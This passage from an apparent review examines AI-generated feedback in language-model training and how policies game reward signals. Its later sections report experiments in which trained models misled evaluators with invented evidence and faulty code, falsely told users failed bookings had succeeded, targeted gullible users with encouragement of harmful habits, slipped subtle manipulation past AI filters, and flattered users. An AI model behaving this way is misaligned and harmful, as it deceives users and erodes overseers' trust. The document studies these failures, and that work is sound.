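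The experiment shows that a developer can easily change the aim of training when a model predicts the verdicts. Some of the models became preachy when trained for too long, and told people who had asked about racism or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help. With human labels, they would have needed new instructions and a new dataset. Being able to change training this easily also gives whoever writes the principles a great deal of influence. Bai and colleagues had chosen theirs ad hoc and thought a larger group should redevelop them.

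### The same pairs with different labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison at Google. They took existing sets of answer pairs with human labels and had PaLM 2 Large, then one of Google's strongest language models, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human evaluators ranked the resulting summaries and helpful answers without seeing any AI verdicts. The table shows how often the evaluators preferred the first model named.

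| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human labels in this table are not statistically significant. For harmlessness, evaluators judged each answer separately. They rated as harmless 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

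The human labels in the harmlessness test came from Anthropic's earlier project, as did those that Constitutional AI outperformed. The apparent advantage of AI labels in both results may therefore reflect weaknesses in one set of human labels.

Both kinds of training made answers longer, which can impress evaluators. After a correction for length, both models still beat the starting model. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after this correction. The summaries also seemed to have different faults. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind ranking of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

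Lee and colleagues found that training on much less accurate AI labels produced a model that people liked almost as much. PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, which overstates its general agreement because the researchers had kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident. When they used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller instead, agreement fell to 62.7%, where chance would give 50%. People preferred the model trained on the smaller labeller's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger labeller, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

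A likely reason is that many of the small labeller's errors were close to random. Small models strongly favour the answer in one position, and the researchers offset this by averaging the verdicts over both orders of the answers. Aouad and colleagues' proxies also kept improving with more data when noise had reversed a third of the labels. Errors that all point the same way would do more damage. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained two models on AI labels of different accuracy, and the one trained on the more accurate labels won significantly more often. The agreement rate is therefore a weak predictor of the trained model's quality.

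Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes, with an AI judge that scored each new answer during training. They prompted the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so equal probabilities for 7 and 8 would give 7.5. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge in both cases, people preferred the directly scored model's summaries to those of the model trained with a reward model 60% of the time. Scoring may have helped too, since He and colleagues found that AI judges match people better when they score answers than when they compare them.

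### A better judge or a better teacher

None of this explains where the improvement comes from. Training usually begins with demonstrations, example answers that the model learns to imitate. In the popular open-source recipes of 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, and the stronger GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that GPT-4's feedback helped mostly by making up for GPT-3.5's weaker demonstrations.

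They held the prompts fixed and changed the models. In the usual method, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained with DPO on GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers to the rest. For most models, this raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points compared with only imitating GPT-3.5. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without any feedback, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers to imitate and judged the pairs, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

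Sharma and colleagues offer the explanation that a judge can only choose among the answers it sees. They simulated a choice among 100 actions, where a weak student's actions ranked around the 40th percentile and a teacher's around the 80th. Training the student on labels for 500,000 pairs of its own actions improved it, but it remained well below a model that had copied the teacher, because the pairs hardly ever included the good actions.

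The quality of the model being trained also limited how much feedback could improve it. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs of its own answers, and 68.5% when trained on pairs from the weaker Llama 7B. Llama 7B's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6% when it was trained on Mistral 7B's pairs instead of its own.

The model that had supplied the training labels also graded the trained models, using the same prompt, and no person graded any of them. The researchers chose this partly to favour AI feedback, because a model trained on GPT-4's verdicts should get high grades from GPT-4. But AI judges also tend to give higher grades to answers that resemble their own, which helps a model that has imitated GPT-4. These biases have opposite effects on the comparison, so the apparent advantage of imitation is uncertain. The finding that feedback adds little to GPT-4's demonstrations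 is firmer, because both models in that comparison had learned from GPT-4's answers.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find writing detailed answers tiring and choosing between two much easier, so the answers they prefer are often better than the ones they would write. For a language model, reading two long answers can cost more than writing one. A developer with access to a strong model should therefore at least try training on its answers before paying for its verdicts. This advice doesn't help a developer whose own model is already the strongest.

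Lee and colleagues report a partial counterexample. Their direct-scoring test on helpfulness used the same model as the judge and the starting model, so no stronger judge was involved. Human evaluators still preferred the trained model 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognise some good answers that it does not reliably write.

Later papers disagree about how strong the judge has to be. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trained a weak model on some labelled data, used it to label much more, and argues that a top model's extra ability does not always make its feedback much better. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), by contrast, models were trained using rubrics for medical and scientific questions, and their quality varied substantially depending on which of five judges was used.

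A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with known answers, from 0.406 to 0.412, or about one more correct answer.

### Giving people only some of the pairs

Constitutional AI used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Developers can also assign each pair of responses to either a person or a model. Lee and colleagues found that combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work.

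Researchers can choose carefully which pairs people label. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labelled the data first, and the researchers trained a reward model on a quarter of it. They then added human labels for selected pairs, which made up 6% of the full dataset for dialogue and 7% for summaries. The corrected reward model relabelled all the data, and the researchers used DPO to train a policy on the result.

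The resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained entirely on human labels. It also beat a policy trained on AI labels plus the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs, so the choice of pairs for humans to label mattered. At Lambert's lowest price of $1 each, human labels for 100,000 pairs would cost $100,000. Having humans label 6% and AI label the rest would cost less than $7,000.

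Human corrections had more room to improve on AI labels in dialogue than in summarisation. With GPT-4o as the AI labeller, training on AI labels alone gave a win rate of 49.2% for dialogue, compared with 55.7% for human labels. For summaries the figures were 59.2% and 60.2%. A scheme with few human labels can beat one that uses only human labels, even though both take them from the same dataset. The researchers explain that the full set contains noise and bias, and that a reward model can smooth out some of the noise.

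Human labels can also guide AI judges directly. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues searched their human-labelled data for pairs of answers similar to each new pair and put them in the judges' prompt as examples. Several models each judged the new pair several times, with the answers in random order, and the system combined their verdicts. After every round, the researchers checked progress against a separate set of human labels.

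Lee and colleagues had found that such techniques could lower the judge's agreement with people. On summaries, agreement fell from 77.4% to 69.8% when eight examples were added to a detailed prompt, and it also fell when several samples of the judge's reasoning were averaged. However, they used the same examples for every pair, and their models were older. Both studies measured agreement with human labels. The debiased DPO of Xia and colleagues instead uses a few human labels to correct the training objective and leaves the judge unchanged.

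### Self-critique and rubrics in current training

Many of the strongest training signals of 2025 and 2026 require no verdict, because a program can check a mathematical answer or test code. No comparable check exists for an essay or a piece of advice. Lambert describes how AI feedback began as a substitute for preference labels and then expanded to such tasks, with a judge's rubric scores as the reward.

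Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, combined rubrics with self-critique to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025. A critic, itself a version of K2, first learns to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic compares them in pairs and ranks them. It works from three kinds of rubric:

- **Core rubrics** describe what a good answer is generally like. It should be clear and relevant, keep the conversation natural, and stay objective without flattering the user.
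- **Prescriptive rubrics** forbid particular tricks. An answer may not open by praising the question, and it may not contain a sentence explaining how well it has met the request.
- **Human-written rubrics** set out what particular kinds of instruction require.

The critic can weigh most of these rubrics against its own judgement, though the developers can make some compulsory. Each prescriptive rubric blocks a way to get a better rating from the critic without improving the answer. Moonshot also penalised answers that exceeded the length limit for their type of task, because reinforcement learning often makes answers much longer.

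To keep the critic accurate, Moonshot continued to train it on tasks with checkable results, using answers that K2 had just written. For example, if the critic rates a tidy date program that ignores leap years above a plainer one that passes the tests, this training can correct the mistake. Because the answers are recent, the critic also keeps up with changes in K2.

Moonshot hoped that what the critic learned from checkable tasks would carry over to subjective ones. This is plausible for skills such as following an argument or noticing an unmet requirement. But code tests can't show whether a consoling message is too cold, so the critic's judgments of taste still depend on the original preference data and the rubrics. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make K2 sound certain when it should not, because they discourage disclaimers and reward a single clear answer.

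As of 17 July 2025, K2 was the top-ranked open model on the LMSYS Arena, a public site where users choose between two anonymous answers, based on over 3,000 votes. That ranking reflects everything Moonshot did to build K2, so we can't tell from it how much the self-critique contributed. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a far larger successor that the company has since released.

### How much outside evidence a self-critic needs

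Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, studied self-critique in a setting where they could measure its errors. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school mathematics problems without giving it the true answers. They then gave the same model its solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

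The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking the accuracy of an identical model trained on the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, as the model filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

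When the researchers included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run. With 1%, it slipped only slightly. A model that writes empty assurances loses reward whenever the judge can see that its answer is wrong, and the model apparently could not tell which problems came with the correct answer. This method resembles Christiano's coin, which sent a tiny random share of cases to a person. The conditions here were favourable, because each problem has one correct number and the judge only has to compare it with the model's.

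When a question has no correct answer, the outside evidence has to come from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each research question. The model receives its main reward when its rubric gives a higher score to the report that people preferred. It also receives a score from an AI judge for the rubric's quality and a penalty if the format is wrong, but only the main reward uses human comparisons.

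*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar check to image generation. A model writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair. A verifier then applies each rubric independently of that model, and the system rewrites or discards any that fail to reproduce the original choice.

Checking rubrics against raters' choices removes those that contradict the choices, but it can keep rubrics that match them for the wrong reason. For example, a rubric might reward length when raters chose the longer report because it covered more. Testing each rubric on many pairs of reports makes this less likely, especially if some pairs have a good short report and a bad long one.

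### Grading by people and grading by AI

The best evidence that AI labels can replace human ones comes from the experiments of Bai and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, because people graded the models. These experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and cover summaries and conversation. Rentschler and Roberts did not need human graders, because they could compare each answer with the known solution. Sharma and colleagues used an AI judge, as do many studies of rubrics, and an AI judge can favour models trained on AI labels.

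The risk of a misleading result is greatest when the same AI judge provides the training labels and evaluates the trained model. If the judge overrates confident answers, a model trained on its verdicts learns to sound confident and then scores well with that judge, whether or not people would rate its answers highly. People might prefer a model trained on human labels, but that model would score lower with this judge.

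*Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 medical prompts from HealthBench using machine-written rubrics, then tested it on another 500 using rubrics written by experts. Its method beat the strongest rival at every stage of training. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged whether answers met the rubrics in both training and the test. If Gemini accepted a vague phrase in training as covering a drug's side effects, it could do so again in the test. The rival method had the same grader, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the scores themselves.

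Developers may also choose the training judge without consulting people. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose its judge by comparing five candidates with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 medical answers. This comparison measures how well a cheap judge predicts the verdicts of expensive ones. If the three expensive models share a mistake, a candidate that repeats it scores higher.

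Human grading also has a problem, because its results can depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people and AI judges both rated answers one at a time and chose between them in pairs. The ratings and the choice did not match for 60% of pairs, and the format used to collect feedback strongly affected how the trained models fared in evaluation.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) suggests how far an AI grader can depart from experts. AI judges compared sections of academic papers written by human experts with versions by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. They preferred the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. The models' versions also scored higher on rubrics written by a language model. The researchers then adjusted the rubrics on a set of good human-written sections until the human versions scored higher, and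 the human versions still scored higher on papers outside that set.

They assumed that the expert's version should win. That is reasonable for carefully chosen papers, but a rubric could succeed by recognising human style instead of good writing, and a policy trained on it might learn to sound human without writing any better. Experts could test for this by comparing the trained model's sections with the originals, without knowing which was which.

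## Training experiments: how models learn to game each signal

A policy games its training signal when it raises its score without doing better work, for example by learning to sound like an expert. Experiments have produced three versions of this problem. A policy can *fool the predictor*, exploiting mistakes that a reward model or AI judge makes but a person would spot. It can *persuade the rater*, so that a person approves bad work. It can also *target susceptible people*, behaving well with most users and manipulating the few who reward manipulation.

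What pays depends on who supplies the verdicts and what the policy knows about them:

| Training signal | Fooling the predictor | Persuading the rater | Targeting susceptible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| True correctness | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Ratings by anonymous hired raters | No gain | Pays | No gain |
| A reward model built on those ratings | Pays | Pays if the reward model has learned the raters' weaknesses | No gain |
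| Ratings by the users themselves | No gain | Pays | Pays |
| A model that predicts those users' ratings | Pays | Pays if the model has learned the users' weaknesses | Pays if the model has learned which users are susceptible |

### Errors that a person would catch

A human reader would have noticed most early examples of gaming. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser from 2017 whose reward was ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. It learned to write summaries that scored well but were barely readable. Another policy, trained on a reward model built from upvotes on the website StackExchange, wrote longer and worse answers. The mathematics model that Rentschler and Roberts trained on its own verdicts filled its solutions with empty assurances, which a human reader would also have noticed.

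Errors of this kind do the least harm, because a developer who reads a few outputs will notice and reject them. They are also the best argument for using expressed verdicts, since a rater will not reward a summary they cannot follow. But people still give high ratings to anything that persuades them.

### Persuading people by training on a prediction

Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy trained only on predicted verdicts would also mislead real people. In their reading task, the policy answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. One reward model was trained to predict people's verdicts on such arguments, and a more general one was trained on users' choices on the LMSYS Arena. For programming problems, the reward was the two-test proxy for human checking described earlier.

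People then judged the policies' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

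| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. After training with the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

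Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the policy was trained than before. Carelessness does not explain the increase, since evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

In the reading task, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments than the earlier policy. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the slips evaluators usually looked for. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and was easier to recognize as faulty.

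The policy had never seen the evaluators' tests, but it had learned to pass simple ones like them. Because the reward missed the same errors that people miss, training moved the policy towards bad programs that people accept. If the reward's mistakes had been unrelated to people's, evaluators would have rejected most of what the policy learned to write. Making a predictor match its raters more closely therefore removes errors that a person would catch, but it keeps or even strengthens the reward for persuading those raters.

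A control run supports this explanation. The researchers rewarded policies for true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Wrong approvals increased much less than under the imitation rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because nothing had trained the policy to make its explanations convincing. In the programming task, their confidence better predicted whether the program worked.

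The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on these policies, although it had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs.

### The dispute over the reading task

Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two features that Wen and colleagues had not mentioned. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o to classify whether these openings contained enough to settle the question, and 86–88% were classified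 as insufficient.

When a policy cannot find the answer and the reward model cannot check it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

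To separate the effects of these changes, they took the full story away again but kept the newer model and the new prompt. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the improvement depended on seeing the story, while the newer model or the new prompt was enough to stop the decline.

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real people with little time cannot check a long article either. They add that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. A reader objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as natural and that several later papers had cited it that way.

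The reply about time has some merit. A passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the evaluators had three. But they could search the passage for the evidence an argument relied on, which the reward model could not do. The evaluators' lack of time also doesn't explain why the policy had access to so little of the story. The reading results show what happens in training when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts, which may be rare at a well-resourced developer.

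Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation in their critique, so nobody has measured whether the corrected policy misleads people. They also retrained only with the general reward model. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might favour dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although it rests on ten evaluators, and the test of whether individual evaluators got worse only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

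### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Developers may also train models on ratings from their own users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Micah Carroll, who co-led the project, has also criticized the reading experiment.

The experiments used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so does not need pairs of answers. In each round, the current policy held conversations with users, the best-rated and worst-rated conversations became training data, and the updated policy went into the next round.

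Language models played the users, following instructions about what the user believed and how the user would rate a reply. Llama 3 8B filled this role in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini filled most of it in the fourth. GPT-4o-mini also measured most of the harmful behaviour. No person rated anything, so the experiments used predicted verdicts in place of real users' expressed verdicts.

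| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
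| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a strong opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

The starting policy, a version of Llama 3 8B with safety training, showed little of this behaviour apart from some bad advice and a good deal of political agreement. Within a few rounds of training it had learned all four patterns, which then grew more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same direction.

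The booking result would hold for ordinary users, since anyone who could not see that a confirmation was false would rate it above an error message. A traveller would find out at the airport, after the rating was already in the training data. The advice setting is less believable, as the researchers concede. Its simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then gave the chatbot better ratings for the rest of the conversation.

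### Why a small minority is enough

In the therapy setting, real users would not all reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. The descriptions of one group implied that its members were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the policy learned to encourage their habits while advising everyone else appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

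Suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and two give one only to encouragement. A policy gets 98 thumbs-up if it always gives sound advice, two if it always encourages, and all 100 if it can tell the users apart and give each what they reward. The gain over always giving sound advice is small, but the policy loses no thumbs-up by pursuing it.

If the same 100 people were anonymous hired raters, the policy could not distinguish the two who would approve of encouragement, so its best strategy would be to give everyone sound advice. Williams and colleagues therefore consider hired raters harder to game, except when the raters converse with the model themselves, as they did in some of Anthropic's early work, because a conversation can reveal a lot about the person who will rate it.

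The simulation shows that a model can learn during training to identify susceptible users if they exist and leave clues. It cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, since the simulated users did so because of their instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote all the user descriptions, following one set of instructions for each group, so real susceptible people may be harder to pick out.

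Targeted behaviour is hard to find with general tests. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, even policies trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the starting policy. When only 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the scores showed no difference. Reading a policy's private reasoning was not enough either, because trained policies that reasoned before replying almost always justified their harmful replies as good for the user.

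### Filtering the training data with AI judges

An outside observer can often see that a user has approved a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations before each round of training and veto the harmful ones. They tried a general instruction, a set of principles in the style of Constitutional AI, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict threshold. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none worked best in every setting.

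Filtering by the judge failed in different ways across the settings. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge detected harmful replies well, but the policy still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from inventing successful bookings, but the policy learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often failed to filter out these replies.

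With a filter in place, the policy had to please the user without being flagged by the judge, and subtle manipulation could do both. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might have recognised the manipulation and blocked it. But a filter removes only what its judge detects, and the policy still trains on the rest.

The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into each round, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the policies' scores on the general tests. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the problem had lessened.

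### How a slight liking for agreement grows

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the most thoroughly studied way of persuading a rater. The standard reference, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and others, 2023), tested which answers people and preference models (also called reward models) prefer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts two of its results: people in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

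The 2023 paper also found that both people and preference models often preferred a well-written flattering answer. Wen and colleagues point out that its human studies used answers from a model instructed to deceive. The human studies therefore show that skilful flattery can win people over, but not that ordinary training produces it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes flattery more common. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with it with probability p. The best policy, as in the derivation of DPO, multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Let m₁ be the average of that factor over agreeing answers and m₀ its average over corrections. The probability of agreement then changes by

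$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

For example, suppose the starting policy agrees 30% of the time and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.1 above every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, and the policy ends up agreeing 54% of the time. With the same reward gap, a policy that gives the correct answer with high probability before training, and so agrees only 1% of the time, ends up agreeing about 3% of the time.

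The averages m₁ and m₀ give most weight to the highest-scoring answers. Under strong optimisation, a few flattering answers that are exceptionally persuasive can therefore make agreement more common, even when corrections score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop flattery from rising above its starting level.

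### At which stage flattery enters a model

The theory takes the starting policy as given, and newer work finds that this policy is often already sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. The table shows the models' scores after they had learned to imitate example answers and again after preference training. Higher scores mean more flattery.

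| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates the user in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, a stage that used no preferences.

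These results do not rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. In all three families' preference data, the preferred answers were more flattering than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. Some of the models also had little room to get worse, since SmolLM3 already agreed with 91.8% of opinions. Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, and could have passed human raters' liking for agreement on to the small models. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the stronger models' developers do not publish their training data. The three families also used DPO or a similar method, so the results do not cover reinforcement learning against a reward model.

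Studies of sycophancy disagree partly because they use the word for different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, every model moved towards it, including those that had only been pretrained on raw text. These pretrained models already gave a professor's claim more weight than that of a stranger described as unreliable.

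The results were different when a user pushed back during a conversation. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often than its pretrained ancestor. This increase was already present after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and raised it further in OLMo 2. Pretrained models gave up far more answers in Yang and colleagues' test, perhaps because the users in that test argued for a specific alternative.

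Yao and colleagues also warn that a model that keeps its answer when a user disagrees is not always resisting flattery. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its confidence in that answer. Later training makes models much more confident, so they can change fewer answers while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. This confidence also makes them more likely to keep a wrong answer when the user is right.

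### What changes with the signal

Replacing a reward model with human raters would stop a policy from being rewarded for unreadable summaries and empty assurances, but it would still be rewarded for persuading people. Hiding the rater's identity prevents the policy from targeting particular raters. Neither change helps a rater who lacks the facts, and the largest improvement in any of these experiments came from letting the policy and its reward model read the story.

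The experiments cover only some combinations of training signal and grader:

| Trained on | Graded by people | Graded by models or by known answers |
|---|---|---|
| A reward imitating hired raters | Wen and colleagues | Wen and colleagues; Chandna and colleagues, with the full story |
| True correctness | Wen and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
| Simulated users' ratings, with and without AI filters | No | Williams and colleagues |
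| Preference labels, using DPO or a similar method | No | Yang and colleagues; Yao and colleagues |
| Real users' ratings | No | No |

The empty last row matters because companies do what it describes. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is evidence from a product, without experimental controls. Ethics and cost make a proper test difficult, since it would require repeatedly releasing a policy that might learn to manipulate the people rating it.

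A safer experiment could compare expressed and predicted verdicts on the programming task. One copy of a policy would train on people's verdicts on its latest programs, and another on a reward model built from the same people's earlier verdicts. Both would see the full problem descriptions. The dataset's tests would show which copy wrote better programs, and new evaluators' verdicts would show which one got more faulty programs approved.

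## Deployed products: user ratings in ChatGPT and automatic approval in Claude Code

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT partly on users' ratings, giving them more influence than before, and withdrew it within days. By contrast, in 2026 Anthropic reduced the role of users' decisions in Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It stopped asking users to approve most actions and let a model approve them instead.

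### A reward based on thumbs

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these ratings became a reward signal for GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. For each update, the company first trains the model to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. When the signals conflict, their weights determine what the model learns. The April update added the thumbs ratings to these signals.

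A thumbs-up is a verdict that a user expressed, but OpenAI does not say how it turned these ratings into a reward for new answers that no user had rated. If it used a reward model, as is usual, GPT-4o learned from predictions of how users would rate its answers.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding flattery in check. It has not said what this signal was. A signal can lose influence even if its scores stay the same, because another signal can be given more weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points above. If thumbs carry 20% of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the flattering answer loses 0.32 points from the primary signal and gains 0.16 from thumbs, so training discourages flattery. If thumbs carry 40%,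 it loses 0.24 and gains 0.32, so training encourages flattery.

### From the trial to the rollback

The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company then gave it to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. The experienced testers who talk to each new model before launch were less happy. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the trial's figures more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

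The launch began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users soon reported that ChatGPT had praised an absurd business idea and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

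The trial was poorly suited to catch the problem because thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the test. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. Researchers run the same risk when they use one AI judge both to label the training data and to grade the trained model. The automated tests did not have this flaw, but they did not measure flattery. The testers could have noticed it, and OpenAI later said that it should have paid closer attention to them.

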